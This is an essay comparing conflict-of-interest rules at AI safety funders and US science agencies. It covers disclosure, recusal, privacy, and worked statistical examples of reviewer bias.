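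If she took all the ratings at face value, she would fund about 15% of the strangers and 5% of her friends, because her ratings of strangers are noisier and so more often extreme. Expected quality would drop to 1.10, compared with 1.27 if she funded the top tenth of each group separately. A quota for strangers can therefore improve on a reviewer who takes ratings at face value, but not on one who knows exactly how unreliable her ratings are.

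**Some good applicants never reach the funder.** The example gives both reviewers the same applications. But Coefficient Giving's staff find most grantees themselves, so a connected reviewer may see only the people her contacts mention. If she hears about half of the field and makes the same number of grants, she must fund the top fifth of those she sees, and expected quality falls from 1.57 to 1.25. If she hears about a quarter, it falls to 0.86, which is worse than the unconnected reviewer does with all the applications. These figures assume that the people she hears about are no better than the rest. Karnofsky would presumably reply that a good network filters out weak applicants before they reach her, and the loss is smaller to the extent that it does.

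**A whole circle can make the same error.** A funder that doubts one friend's opinion might ask several more, which helps if their mistakes are unrelated and so tend to cancel out. But suppose everyone in the circle believes the same mistaken theory of how AI will develop, and this adds a shared error of variance 1 to all their ratings. Expected quality then cannot rise above 1.24, however many of them the funder asks. Asking five outsiders with unrelated errors, each as noisy as the unconnected reviewer, would give an expected quality of about 1.46.

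Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, found a similar problem when several organisations rely on one source of advice. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. If both use the same ranking, the second firm takes the best remaining name on a list whose mistakes have already affected the first choice. If the second firm uses its own ranking, its choice reflects an independent judgement. They proved that under fairly general conditions, sharing a ranking can lead the two firms to hire worse people overall, even when the shared ranking is more accurate than either firm's own. Two AI safety funders that consult the same few friends could have the same problem.

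*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) replies that a shared judgment can match or beat separate ones if it pools everything the separate judges know. Whether a circle of friends does this depends on how its members form their views. Ten friends who each study a proposal before comparing notes give the funder ten opinions, but the funder gets something closer to one if nine of them rely on what the tenth told them.

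Ben Hoffman raised a related worry in *Effective Altruism is self-recommending* (2017). He argued that GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, measured its impact by the attention and money people entrusted to it, and that Open Philanthropy had then asked for more trust because people already trusted it. He wanted funders to check actual results before they committed more. Without such checks, people in a network can keep believing in a member mainly because the other members do. Coefficient Giving's tracked forecasts partly address this, provided they concern results and someone outside the network decides whether they came true.

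**Project quality may have heavier tails than a normal curve.** On a normal curve, the best of a thousand applicants is only about three standard deviations above average. Hits-based funders assume a much more lopsided distribution, in which one project can be worth hundreds of ordinary ones. Missing the best project then does more harm, and equally so whether a strict conflict-of-interest rule excludes a friend or favouritism excludes a stranger. The claim that a few grants matter most therefore gives a funder no reason to prefer friends unless friends also help it find those grants.

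In *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) calculated when reserving a place for an undervalued group would raise the total worth of a committee's finalists. Their model committee picks a few finalists from two groups, seeing one group's true worth but dividing the other's by a fixed number. Suppose strangers to the funder are the undervalued group, there are two places, the groups are the same size, and the chance that a candidate's worth exceeds *x* is 1/*x*². The break-even divisor is then about 1.85, so reserving a place raises the total only if the committee sees strangers at less than about 54% of their true worth. Apart from this bias, the committee judges everyone accurately, so the result leaves out any advantage a funder gains from having better information about people it knows.

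Heavy tails also affect how much that advantage matters. Karnofsky expected the best ideas to look strange or weak to most people when they first heard of them. If he was right, outsiders make their largest errors about the projects that matter most. If reviewers' errors were instead the same size for every project, an enormous hit would stand out even to a badly informed stranger.

### Which premises evidence could test

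At least one person has tried to find out whether a few grants produce most of the impact. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* (2016), Peter Wildeford offered $1,500 for a study comparing large foundations' biggest successes with their total spending. He later raised the offer to $2,000 and found a volunteer. In August 2017 he reported that the project was not feasible as planned, because most of the ten largest foundations had no public digital grant records and the rest typically started theirs after 2000. The test would be even harder in AI safety, because funders can rarely tell which grants reduced the risk.

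The claim that well-connected people are better judges is easier to test, because it depends on the sizes of *s* and *t*. A funder could have a connected and an unconnected reviewer rate the same applications independently, then compare both sets of ratings with what the applicants later achieved. It would also need to follow some of the applicants it rejected, to learn about the good ones it missed. Researchers have studied connected reviewers in other fields, where there are far more decisions to compare.

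Whether shutting out friends would lose the best grants is also a factual question, but the answer depends on the rule. A funder could record who first suggested each grant and whether any unconnected reviewer would have approved it. If its biggest successes were grants that only friends had supported, Karnofsky would have a strong case against a ban. He would not yet have a strong case against recusal, because a friend who steps back from the decision can still tell the others about the project. Because big successes are rare, a single funder might need decades of records to learn much.

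The conclusion that conflicts should not get extreme weight is partly a value judgment. Even with evidence of how many good grants a rule prevents, a funder would still have to decide how many to give up to be fair to applicants it does not know, or to keep the trust of people who cannot see its reasons. Karnofsky thought in 2017 that fixed processes could suit funders who wanted to minimise the risk of seeming unfair, with governments as the usual example, but were much less appealing for a funder in search of hits.

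## The case for managing ties inside the organisation

A funder that accepts Karnofsky's argument still has to decide what to do when a staff member's friend applies for a grant. Coefficient Giving and EA Funds, which ran the Long-Term Future Fund, take broadly similar approaches. They hold that ties are unavoidable in such a small field and often bring useful knowledge, so staff should disclose them to the colleagues working on the grant, who should then adjust the process. Neither funder requires its staff to disclose ties publicly.

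The argument for disclosing ties only inside the organisation is that a tie matters most to someone who can act on it. An approver who learns that the investigator is a close friend of the applicant can read the investigator's write-up more sceptically, ask for a second opinion or give the case to someone else, while a stranger who reads about the friendship in a grants database can do none of these things. Publication also puts the applicant's private life on the record because she asked for money, and it gives an investigator who expects to see her friendships in print a reason to keep quiet about them. All this assumes that colleagues act on what they learn, so the details of the internal process matter a great deal.

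### Coefficient Giving's policy

According to Coefficient Giving's published summary of its internal policy, each grant investigator keeps a list of relationships and financial interests that could cause a conflict in her work. The list must include her close personal and professional relationships and anyone who supports her financially. The summary sets no time limits, so a job she left fifteen years ago counts if the old employer might apply for a grant.

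The policy requires her to update the list at least once a year and encourages her to add new conflicts as they arise. A friendship that began in February could stay off the list until the following January. She must still tell her manager and the other approvers about any conflict when she opens an investigation or considers a renewal.

The legal team reviews the list, consulting the organisation's leadership and sometimes the investigator, and then recommends a remedy. The mildest remedy is to tell the other approvers about the tie. A stronger one is to have an independent reviewer evaluate the grant, and the strongest is to take the investigator off the case. The choice depends on how strong the conflict is, whether reasonable alternative reviewers are available, and how great the risk of bias or apparent unfairness is.

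The policy doesn't weight these criteria, but the worked example above shows why the first two make sense. The connected reviewer's honest errors have a variance of 0.25 and her favouritism has a variance of 1, so the applicants she funds have an expected quality of 1.17. Suppose the legal team can find an impartial reviewer who knows the field less well, with a noise variance of 1. If he replaces her, expected quality rises to 1.24. If the funder instead averages their two ratings, the variance of the combined error is (1.25 + 1) / 4 = 0.5625, and expected quality rises to 1.40. Adding a second reviewer works better than recusal here because the funder keeps most of what the connected reviewer knows and reduces the effect of her favouritism.

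Recusal becomes the better choice once the variance of her favouritism passes 2.75, or 6.5 if the only available replacement is the badly informed reviewer with a noise variance of 2.25. The funder therefore has reason to ask both how intense the conflict is and what the alternatives are. These figures are invented and assume that the two reviewers form their opinions separately. If the second reviewer reads the friend's enthusiastic write-up first and mostly agrees with it, the funder is back near 1.17.

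The criterion about alternatives may make the policy mildest in the smallest subfields, where alternative reviewers are scarcest. Those are also the subfields where everyone is most likely to know everyone else.

Coefficient Giving's staff should also refuse gifts from grantees, applicants and contractors if they can do so politely, and must disclose any they accept that is worth more than $50. They need advance approval for outside fees or wages, even at market rates. They must also report offers of free travel or conference tickets to the legal team, which may ask them to decline and charge the cost to Coefficient Giving instead.

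Coefficient Giving generally discourages its staff from joining nonprofit boards, especially those of grantees or potential grantees, because a director's duties of loyalty and confidentiality can conflict with a staff member's job. It suggests attending board meetings as an observer or giving detailed feedback instead, but allows board service under certain conditions. An arrangement like the 2017 board seat at OpenAI would now go against this general advice.

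The policy also forbids all staff from trading in companies on a restricted list or using important non-public information to trade. It covers individual shares, bets on prediction markets and impact certificates (tradable claims to credit for a charitable project), but exempts index funds. The summary does not name the restricted companies. The policy as summarised does not require staff to sell shares they already own, but a grant investigator would have to include such shares on her disclosure list if they might cause a conflict.

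The main addition since the 2025 text, which the organisation published under the name Open Philanthropy, is a section on boards. Under the 2025 text, the legal team drew up a list of "material conflicts" that required the investigator to take certain steps. The current text has the team recommend measures instead, but still refers to required steps, so the practice may be the same. It also drops the rules on giving gifts to outsiders.

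The examples are a bigger loss for outside readers. The 2025 text distinguished one-off conflicts, such as a grantee paying for a staff member to attend an event, from continuing ones, such as a staff member having a spouse who was an executive at a grantee, or investigating a grant to a friend or romantic partner. The internal policy may still contain these examples, but an applicant who reads the current summary learns that her investigator must disclose a close friendship and has less idea of which situations the organisation considers typical conflicts.

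### EA Funds and the only expert

EA Funds began from a stricter default. It published a beta version of its internal policy and said it hoped to publish a polished one when it had the staff. Under the policy, fund managers were to avoid actual and perceived conflicts while making sure that all relevant information still reached the people deciding. The policy covered romantic and sexual relationships, close working relationships, close friendships and living together. A manager with such a tie was to tell the fund's chair, and a chair with one was to tell the executive director. They did not have to reveal what kind of relationship it was, though the policy suggested indicating roughly how serious the concern was.

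By default, the manager then did not discuss the grant or vote on it. She also gave up access to the evaluation document without reading it, so that her colleagues could write frankly about her friend. If the applicant was her partner or best friend, the others voted in that document instead of the usual shared table, presumably so that she could not see their votes. They could still ask for her opinion, as they might with any outside referee. In one of the policy's examples, a manager's close friend applies for a community-building grant. The manager reads the version of the application that the fund sends to referees and gives her thoughts to the primary investigator.

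In a second, harder example, someone applies for money to do technical AI safety research and lives with the only person who knows the research area. The fund would first consider passing the application to another good grantmaker. If the others were too busy or, in EA Funds' view, lacked good judgment, the managers would discuss the conflict carefully, perhaps involve the executive director or the trustees, and possibly make the grant anyway. EA Funds preferred an evaluation by someone with a conflict to no evaluation or a much worse one.

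A strict rule would have harmed this applicant, who had done nothing wrong, by turning her away because of her address. But the exception depends on what EA Funds thinks of rival grantmakers, and people in a close circle may rate outsiders' judgment poorly partly because the outsiders disagree with them. The policy set no test for good judgment, though it did require the chair and the executive director to discuss the case before the fund went ahead.

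In practice, EA Funds seems to have been looser than its written default. A later head of the organisation said it often advised managers to proceed as usual, or to join the discussion but not vote. One fund manager described a personal rule of always withdrawing for romantic partners, very likely for housemates and employers, and probably for close friends, while only disclosing other ties. A help page, EA Funds' *Will the EA Infrastructure Fund make grants to Effective Ventures Foundation*, requires managers closely associated with a potential recipient not to advocate for the grant, which is a narrower restriction than leaving the discussion. The policy did have penalties for breaches, from advice to be more careful to removing the manager and returning the money.

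The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) provides some outside evidence of how well informal management of conflicts worked at Effective Ventures Foundation UK, the charity then behind EA Funds. The inquiry followed the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that, along with its affiliates, had funded the charity. One trustee was also chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and another was an unpaid adviser to its Future Fund. The Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, found that it was sometimes unclear which organisation the two were acting for. The charity's governing document explained how to manage conflicts, but nobody had formally trained trustees or staff to recognise and report them. Until October 2022, new trustees did not have to disclose potential conflicts when they joined.

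Even so, the Commission found no evidence that conflicts over the FTX Foundation's money had gone unmanaged or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests. Conscientious people can apparently handle serious conflicts without much formal procedure, although the Commission thought the lack of procedure had exposed the charity to risk. Donors could not have established any of this themselves, because they lack the legal powers the Commission used to obtain documents from the trustees and third parties.

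### What the newer funds publish

The managers of the Transformative AI Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund's successor, have promised to be "transparent by default". According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, they will list public grants in a database and issue quarterly reports, the first before the end of 2026. The announcement does not cover conflicts of interest, and neither does the fund's official page, EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. Outsiders cannot tell whether the new team inherited the old internal policy.

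The old fund's managers publicly addressed one conflict when they closed the fund. They planned to distribute about $2.8 million, mostly through Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that one of them, Oliver Habryka, had just started. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that Lightcone waived its 5% fees, which would have been about $140,000 on the full amount, to avoid any perception of a conflict. A commenter welcomed the waiver but said that bias in choosing recipients mattered more than fees. The commenter was sure that many recipients would be friends and former colleagues of the people handing out the money, but considered this inevitable, and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it.

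Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking* describes two checks that could restrain an investigator who is friendly with an applicant. At least two team members must consider a grant exceptional before Longview recommends it, and the written recommendation gives donors the best case against the grant. The page contains no conflict-of-interest policy.

Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund*, reviewed some of Longview's private files on behalf of Giving What We Can and found that Longview had discussed potential conflicts of interest in its reasoning for one older grant. The same file contained nothing negative about the track records of the people the grant would support, which Townsend thought suggested some lack of even-handedness. He also had to disclose a conflict of his own, because Giving What We Can had started the fund and written its publicity.

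Another outside review is not expected soon. In 2026 Giving What We Can approached eight potential evaluators of giving opportunities in this area, and only one, Longview's nuclear weapons fund, was available and ready for assessment. Giving What We Can plans to evaluate the Transformative AI Fund in early 2027, according to *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*.

### How government science funders treat reviewers

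The US government funds far more research than any AI safety donor and has much more exact conflict-of-interest rules for the scientists who review applications. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, last updated its guidance on November 16, 2026. Reviewers cannot serve on the panel if they would gain money directly from the grant or have a major role in the project. Reviewers with a lesser conflict can stay on the panel, but they must leave the room for that application and cannot read, discuss or score it. Lesser conflicts include an indirect financial interest above $10,000, a professional relationship with a key applicant in the past three years, and a trainee–adviser relationship in the past ten years.

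The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other kinds of basic research, looks further back. Its January 2026 form for panellists covers anyone they worked or published with in the past 48 months, anyone they co-edited a journal or conference volume with in the past 24 months, and any employer they left in the past 12 months. It also covers their PhD advisers and students for life, and the employers of anyone in their household, including housemates. A panellist who notices one of these ties must stop work at once and contact the NSF programme officer.

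| | Coefficient Giving | EA Funds' internal policy | NIH | NSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close friend | Disclose; remedy varies | Recusal by default | Ask the review officer | Conflict if it casts doubt on impartiality |
| Housemate | Not named | Recusal by default | Not named; general test applies | Conflict if the housemate's employer is involved |
| Past collaborator | Not named | Recusal by default if close; no time limit | 3 years | 48 months |
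| Former adviser or student | Disclose mentors and mentees; no time limit | Recusal by default if close; no time limit | 10 years | For life, if PhD |
| Who decides | Legal team, with leadership | Fund chair or executive director | Scientific review officer | Programme officer |
| When no other expert is available | May affect the remedy | Conflicted evaluation possible | Waiver from a senior official | Waiver with ethics approval |

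Friendship is harder to define than co-authorship, and the government rules are vaguer about it. An older NIH chart, *Reviewer Guidance on Conflict of Interest Assessment*, tells reviewers to contact the review officer if an application involves a close personal friend. Otherwise NIH relies on a general test of whether a reasonable person would question the reviewer's impartiality. Siblings also fall under that test, because the regulation from HHS, NIH's parent department, defines close relatives as parents, spouses, domestic partners and children, whereas NSF names siblings explicitly.

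Like EA Funds, NIH sometimes has to choose between a conflicted expert and no expert. NIH's *Revised Policy for Managing Conflict of Interest in the Initial Peer Review* (2012) lets an official waive recusal for an actual conflict if there is no other practical way to get competent advice and the conflict is unlikely to affect the integrity of that advice. A staff member has to justify the request in writing, and a single senior official, who cannot delegate the power, has to approve it before the meeting. EA Funds left the exception to the people running the fund, who might know both housemates.

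Neither agency tells the public about individual ties. NIH officers may not confirm to an applicant whether a particular reviewer had a conflict, and NSF keeps reviewers' identities as confidential as it can. The comparison therefore gives Coefficient Giving some support, because it shows that a funder can have strict rules and still keep relationships private. It gives less support to deciding most cases individually, since both agencies publish fixed periods and require their reviewers to step aside unless someone grants an exception.

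Strictness is easier for these agencies, however, because the other panellists can still score an application if one leaves the room, whereas a grant investigator may be the only person at her organisation who has studied it. Panellists' scores are also only advisory. Cobb (2026) explains in *NIH Proposes Changes to Peer Review Reporting Outcomes* that NIH directs its institutes to weigh peer review results alongside their own priorities and budgets.

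Private foundations can adopt a stricter default too. The Moore Foundation's *Conflicts of Interest Policy* bars trustees and employees from any decision in which they have a potential conflict unless the foundation has resolved it under the policy. How strict the rule is in practice depends on what counts as resolving a conflict.

NSF may have become stricter still. Academic Jobs, a higher-education website, reported that an internal policy effective August 3, 2026 bars anyone with an institutional conflict on even one proposal from serving on the panel at all. A rule like that would be hard to apply in AI safety. If a funder asked ten specialists to review forty applications, every specialist could easily have worked for at least one applicant's organisation.

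### One application under each set of rules

Suppose a researcher at a small nonprofit wants $120,000 to study whether AI models hide dangerous abilities from the people testing them, and the nonprofit submits the application. She shares a house with the investigator who receives it. She also wrote a paper with the person who would approve it, though they finished the paper three and a half years ago and have not worked together since.

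At Coefficient Giving, the investigator should disclose the shared house. The legal team would probably regard the conflict as intense. The team might take her off the case if a colleague knew the subject. Otherwise, it might let her continue alongside an independent reviewer, or simply tell the approver about the conflict. The approver's position is less clear. The published rules require people who investigate or recommend grants to keep a list, and the list does not name former co-authors. He would be expected to tell the legal team about the paper if he thought it created a potential conflict, but he might well think it did not. The public database could then list a recommended grant without mentioning either tie.

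EA Funds' policy would normally have removed the investigator from the discussion and the vote. She would have told the chair she had a conflict, without having to mention the house, and her colleagues could have consulted her as a referee. The approver and the chair would have judged whether an old paper amounted to a "close work relationship". If the investigator was the only person who understood the research, she might still have evaluated her housemate.

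Longview's published process requires two team members to find the grant exceptional. It does not rule out the housemate and the former co-author as those two. The Transformative AI Fund has published too little to predict an outcome.

If the investigator and the approver sat on an NIH review panel, the investigator would have to report the shared house to the review officer, who would almost certainly send her out of the room. The approver could stay, because his collaboration ended more than three years ago, unless he or the officer doubted that he could be objective. On an NSF panel, both would have to stop and contact the programme officer, because NSF's 48 months would not yet have run out. NSF's *Potentially Disqualifying Conflicts of Interest* still allows the agency to waive such a conflict.

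The same approver could therefore take part at NIH but would need permission at NSF, only because the agencies drew the line in different places. Funders who prefer judgment can fairly point out that a legal team learns very little about a relationship from a paper finished 42 months ago, because the two people may have become close friends or barely spoken since. But the applicant could look up either government rule in advance and check that the agency had followed it, which she could not do at Coefficient Giving.

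### Why funders want discretion, and what it depends on

Coefficient Giving and EA Funds both want to keep the knowledge that connected staff bring. The 2020 *Draft of a COI policy for the Long Term Future Fund* argued that full recusal should be rare when a fund expects to know many of its grantees. Even NIH's detailed rules need exceptions for people who share a research network or co-authored a paper with a very large number of authors.

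Discretion may also encourage honest disclosure. If disclosing a friendship always meant being taken off the case, an investigator who badly wanted her friend's project to succeed would have a reason to call him an acquaintance. Coefficient Giving's promise never to penalise over-disclosure works better when disclosure usually leads to a conversation with the legal team.

But every one of these systems relies on people to report their own conflicts. NIH's *Pre-Meeting Conflict of Interest Certification* explains that the agency depends on reviewers to identify theirs, and that it blocks them from submitting critiques and scores until they have signed a certification. They certify again after the meeting. Signing makes it harder to forget a tie or to plead ignorance later, but it does not help much when a reviewer sincerely believes that living with an applicant is not a conflict. An agency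 can check co-authorship against published papers, but it has no public record of friendships to check.

The people who receive the disclosure may belong to the same circle. Telling an approver that the investigator is the applicant's friend is a weak safeguard if the approver is her friend too, or already admires her work because mutual friends praise it. The legal team is probably more detached, but it consults the organisation's leadership, who may also know the applicant. Coefficient Giving's summary does not define an independent reviewer, and a reviewer with no personal tie to the applicant could still have learned everything they know about her from people who have one.

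A funder could reduce this problem with little extra work, though fixed rules would not remove it. The funder could choose an independent reviewer who is not one of the investigator's contacts, and ask for a rating before the reviewer sees the investigator's write-up. It could also require its approvers to keep a list of their relationships, as investigators already do.

Coefficient Giving and EA Funds have not published figures on how often investigators disclose a tie, someone orders an independent review, or anyone steps aside. They could release yearly totals without naming anyone, so privacy is a poor reason to withhold them. Readers cannot tell from Coefficient Giving's published policy whether its legal team has recused investigators from most of their close friends' applications or has never recused anyone.

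## The case for recusal and public disclosure

Some people want grantmakers to publish their staff's ties to applicants, usually beside the description of the grant, rather than only have staff tell their colleagues. They argue that donors and the public cannot judge how far to trust a recommendation without knowing who was close to whom. They also want anyone with a serious conflict to stay out of the decision altogether. A reviewer who gives up her vote but keeps arguing for a friend's project may still, in effect, decide whether it gets the money.

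Small donors probably have the most to gain from disclosure. In *Request for Feedback*, the commenter Larks pointed out that Open Philanthropy mainly advised a few very rich people, who presumably knew many private details and had considerable influence over it. Donors to the Long-Term Future Fund had to rely on what the fund published. Larks compared Open Philanthropy to a private company, which has to disclose almost nothing, and the fund to a public one. But Open Philanthropy's decisions also matter a great deal to applicants and other funders, who cannot privately ask its staff about their ties either.

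### What Open Philanthropy stopped publishing

Until August 2017, Open Philanthropy included relationship disclosures in its public write-ups of grants. The two sentences about OpenAI are the best-known example, but such disclosures were common in AI safety. Issa Rice, writing online as riceissa (2017), tabulated which of 202 grants had one. Six of the 11 grants on AI risk did, compared with 6 of 64 in criminal justice reform and 20 of all 191 grants outside AI. The six AI grants made up about $36 million of the $44 million granted for AI risk, though OpenAI alone accounted for $30 million.

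Disclosed ties were about five times as common in AI risk as elsewhere. The staff who handled AI may have known more of their grantees, or they may have been more careful to report their ties. The table leaves out rejected applicants, so it cannot show whether ties helped anyone get money.

That same month, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing ties and removed most of the old disclosures from its website. By then, riceissa had recorded 88 entries, sometimes several for one grant. Open Philanthropy said that its view of what was important to share had changed, and that it now saw some of the disclosures as a needless intrusion into the private lives of staff and grantees. It left a few in place where people had already discussed the tie elsewhere, or where readers needed it to understand the basic case for the grant. It also said it might still publish a tie if doing so would help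 others learn from its work and give more effectively.

These exceptions do little to reassure a suspicious donor. The ties most likely to go undisclosed were the ones nobody had discussed in public, which a donor would have had trouble discovering any other way. A member of the Effective Altruism Forum later noted that if Open Philanthropy faced the situation of March 2017 again, it might not mention the matter publicly at all.

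On August 30, Vipul Naik posted about the new policy on Facebook, where he had written about the OpenAI grant in March. He also ran the Donations List Website, which kept a table of the disclosures from before the change, according to Rice's *Donations List Website tutorial and request for feedback*. Removing the disclosures from Open Philanthropy's own site therefore gave the people named in them only limited privacy. The change made much more difference to later grants, because nobody outside Open Philanthropy could compile a similar table for them.

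Larks criticised the change in 2020 as part of a general move towards secrecy. Open Philanthropy had given reasons for writing less about its grants, but Larks thought reasons such as the complexity of the issues had little to do with conflicts. Open Philanthropy's *Why we don’t write in detail about every grant* mentions the staff time needed to write clearly, which is also a weak reason for leaving out a sentence about a friendship. Larks now had to assume a significant chance that any given decision was unfairly biased. But Larks did not address privacy, which is the better argument for the policy.

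The lack of published ties also made later accusations hard to settle, because neither side could say how many grants involved a tie. *Criticism thread what things should OpenPhil improve on* alleged that strong or intimate connections with Open Philanthropy's staff greatly improved an organisation's chance of funding for technical alignment research, and seemed almost necessary. It blamed the funder's structure and the community's norms rather than any individual. One commenter replied that the post's list of well-funded groups, all in the San Francisco Bay Area, was only a subset. Another explained that people who care about AI safety tend to move to Berkeley because everyone else is there. They then go to the same parties, work in the same offices and sometimes date one another, so ties would be common even if grantmakers were perfectly fair.

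GiveWell, where Open Philanthropy began, has never stopped publishing its conflicts of interest. Its *Relationship Disclosures* (2013), last updated in May 2025, covers social, romantic, family and financial relationships between its staff and the people it funds, and often gives the person's role in the funding decision. For example, Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, sits on GiveWell's board, and the heads of two charities that GiveWell funds serve on the trust that chooses some of Anthropic's directors. GiveWell reports that she recuses herself from board decisions about those two people and their organisations. It also discloses that a staff member once rented an apartment from a board member of one of the charities.

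The page lets outsiders follow how GiveWell handled a tie to a grantee over time. In 2022 GiveWell's former managing director, who had just become head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, gave input on a $10.4 million grant to his new employer. GiveWell says he took no part in its discussions with the charity about two later grants. Readers may still wonder whether his former colleagues were impartial, but they know about the tie and can ask about it.

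GiveWell's experience shows that a funder can publish named ties for more than a decade and keep working. But most of the ties on its page are past jobs, board seats and consulting work, which would embarrass few people. Its experience is weaker evidence of what would happen if a fund in Berkeley published the names of its staff's former romantic partners.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's draft

In February 2020 Oliver Habryka, one of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers, posted a draft conflict-of-interest policy and asked for comments. The draft extended a set of general rules, also unfinished, to managers' personal lives. The general rules covered jobs, board seats and financial interests. Under them, a manager could not propose, argue for or vote for a grant to her own organisation, but she could answer questions neutrally or argue against the grant.

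| Relationship with the applicant | Tell the other managers | Publish if the fund makes the grant | Stay out of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romantic or sexual partner, now or in the past year | Yes | Not usually | Yes |
| Close relative | Yes | Not usually | Yes |
| Earlier partner, if the relationship was substantial | Yes | Yes, unless the manager withdraws | Optional |
| Partner of the manager's current partner | Yes | Yes, unless the manager withdraws | Optional |
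| Housemate | Yes | Yes, unless the manager withdraws | Optional |
| Employer or funder of the manager's partner or very close friend | Yes | Yes, unless the manager withdraws | Optional |
| Close friend, or collaborator on a significant project | Yes | Not clear | Not required |
| Ordinary friend | No | No | Not required |

The draft's definitions were unusually exact. A relationship might count as substantial if it had lasted more than three dates or two weeks. A close friend was someone the manager had spent roughly four hours a month with over the past year, alone or in a small group. A significant project had at least $10,000 at stake or had taken more than 50 hours of the manager's time.

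The draft also covered ill feeling, which is absent from most of the debate about favouritism. It encouraged managers to consider disclosing a past quarrel with an applicant, or a project of their own that competed with the applicant's. The same non-binding guidance covered large favours, intense experiences such as a week-long silent retreat, and any case where a manager would find it unusually hard to say no.

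The fund expected to give many grants to people its managers already knew, so it wanted few recusals and offered to be open about these relationships instead. Because it did not usually publish recusals, a manager could keep an old relationship private by giving up her vote on the grant.

The new draft rules had two weaknesses. They defined recusal as not voting and did not require the manager to leave the discussion. They were also inconsistent with the general rules on partners. The general rules treated an organisation that employed a manager's partner as her own, so she had to recuse herself, whereas the draft let her vote if the fund published the tie.

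### The dispute over recusal

The commenter willbradshaw found the draft too lax and wanted managers to recuse themselves from decisions about close friends and active collaborators. Habryka replied that usually only one or two managers understood a project well enough to judge it, and they were also the most likely to know the applicant. If they withdrew, the others would have to either take their word for it or turn down some of the fund's best opportunities. He thought taking their word would be worse than an open vote, because the other managers' votes would look independent when they mostly reflected trust in a colleague.

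Larks drew the opposite conclusion from the same problem. A Supreme Court justice who steps aside from a case takes no part in the debate or the vote. Larks wrote that the policy would have achieved nothing if a manager with a conflict still made the decision, and that the other managers should investigate the application themselves.

The reviewers in the earlier worked example show how much this extra work matters. The friend's opinion has an error variance of 1.25, made up of 0.25 of honest error and 1 of favouritism. A colleague who has read only the proposal has an error variance of 2.25. The best way to combine two independent estimates is to weight each by one divided by its error variance:

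- friend's opinion: 1 / 1.25 = 0.80
- colleague's own reading: 1 / 2.25 = 0.44

So even a colleague who knows exactly how biased the friend tends to be should give her view nearly twice the weight of his own. If he doesn't know about the friendship and takes her for an impartial expert, her weight rises to 1 / 0.25 = 4, nine times his own. Taking away her vote doesn't change these weights. But if he investigates properly and cuts his error variance to 1, his own view gets a weight of 1, slightly more than hers when he accounts for her bias. With these invented figures, Larks is right that recusal achieves little unless someone else investigates.

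Other commenters thought a fund could arrange this fairly easily. Ozzie Gooen suggested that the manager who knew the applicant could be the point of contact while someone else decided, which would also spare friends the awkwardness of judging each other. Jonas Vollmer saw little downside to recusal, because the manager could still pass on information and her colleagues would have to look harder at the grant. He thought Habryka's alternative, in which colleagues would veto grants that seemed to result from a conflict, was more fragile because it depended on colleagues paying attention. An anonymous commenter proposed hiding the final discussion and vote from the recused manager.

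Habryka answered that the fund did not have the time, because its managers worked part-time and could realistically spend no more than an hour together on each grant. In his experience, people who recused themselves also stopped explaining why a project was important, and the project then became much less likely to get funded. He argued that a strict rule would penalise projects for working closely with grantmakers and would penalise grantmakers for getting to know the projects they were excited about.

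His main example was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. He believed that several Open Philanthropy staff had worked on projects that grew into the centre, that some of them later took jobs there, and that those who knew most about the grants had probably not recused themselves. He was guessing about another organisation's procedures, but if he was right, a strict recusal rule would have excluded the people who helped make the project possible.

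The argument from time is strong for a committee of part-time volunteers or contractors, but much weaker for a large funder. Habryka himself accepted that an organisation whose staff could spend hundreds of hours talking might cope with recusals. Coefficient Giving, whose full investigations take months, is much closer to that. In the longer term, Gooen proposed putting more resources into deciding grants so that a fund could adopt stricter rules.

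Recusal may discourage applicants from getting to know grantmakers, but a lax rule gives them a reason to befriend grantmakers, which will be hardest for people who live far from the main social circles. One anonymous commenter agreed with Habryka that nobody should lose a grant because of their personal life, but thought the fund should find a way to prevent this while keeping strict rules. The commenter also recommended recruiting managers with fewer ties to the Bay Area. Habryka replied that he was already the only manager who lived there, and that he still expected mandatory recusal for friendships to very often leave only one manager to vote.

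Ben Pace doubted that friends needed to recuse themselves at all. He pointed out that chief executives often live or socialise with their closest colleagues and still decide sensibly when to move or dismiss them. But a company will probably lose money in the end if it keeps promoting the wrong friends, while an AI safety fund may never find out that it is backing the wrong ones. Another commenter, HowieL, similarly argued that an organisation may need extra outside supervision if it isn't subject to market discipline.

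Habryka preferred disclosure partly because it would let donors see what the fund was doing. They could object to a grant to a manager's housemate, but they could not see a good grant the fund had missed because the only expert had recused themselves. He planned to start with lax rules, publish the ties for a while and tighten the rules if donors objected to the results.

The fund does not seem to have adopted the draft in this form. EA Funds' later internal policy reversed both of the draft's main choices by making recusal the default and not requiring public grant reports to mention conflicts or recusals. The policy still let a manager with a conflict evaluate a grant as a last resort, after the chair and the executive director had discussed the case. Donors would then have the protection of neither recusal nor public disclosure.

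### Privacy and intimate detail

The draft's plan to publish past relationships drew the firmest objections. One anonymous commenter doubted that a fund should ever publish them, because people might not apply, or might feel pressured to reveal something in order to make or receive a grant, and some would regret it later. HowieL agreed, especially if relationships as short as two weeks counted. A fund manager chose a job that came with such rules, but an applicant who needs the money has less freedom to refuse, and a former partner may have no choice at all.

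Some readers also disliked the wording. One commenter thought the references to drugs, sex and "metamours" (partners of one's partner) would put off a conservative donor who read the policy closely. HowieL feared that such details would distract donors without telling them anything useful. If similar funds had the same conflicts but described them as "important social relationships", it would seem that only the fund with the franker policy had staff who took psychedelics with their grantees. He also noted that, under exact thresholds, a manager who does not disclose a friendship reveals to the friend that it is not close enough to require disclosure.

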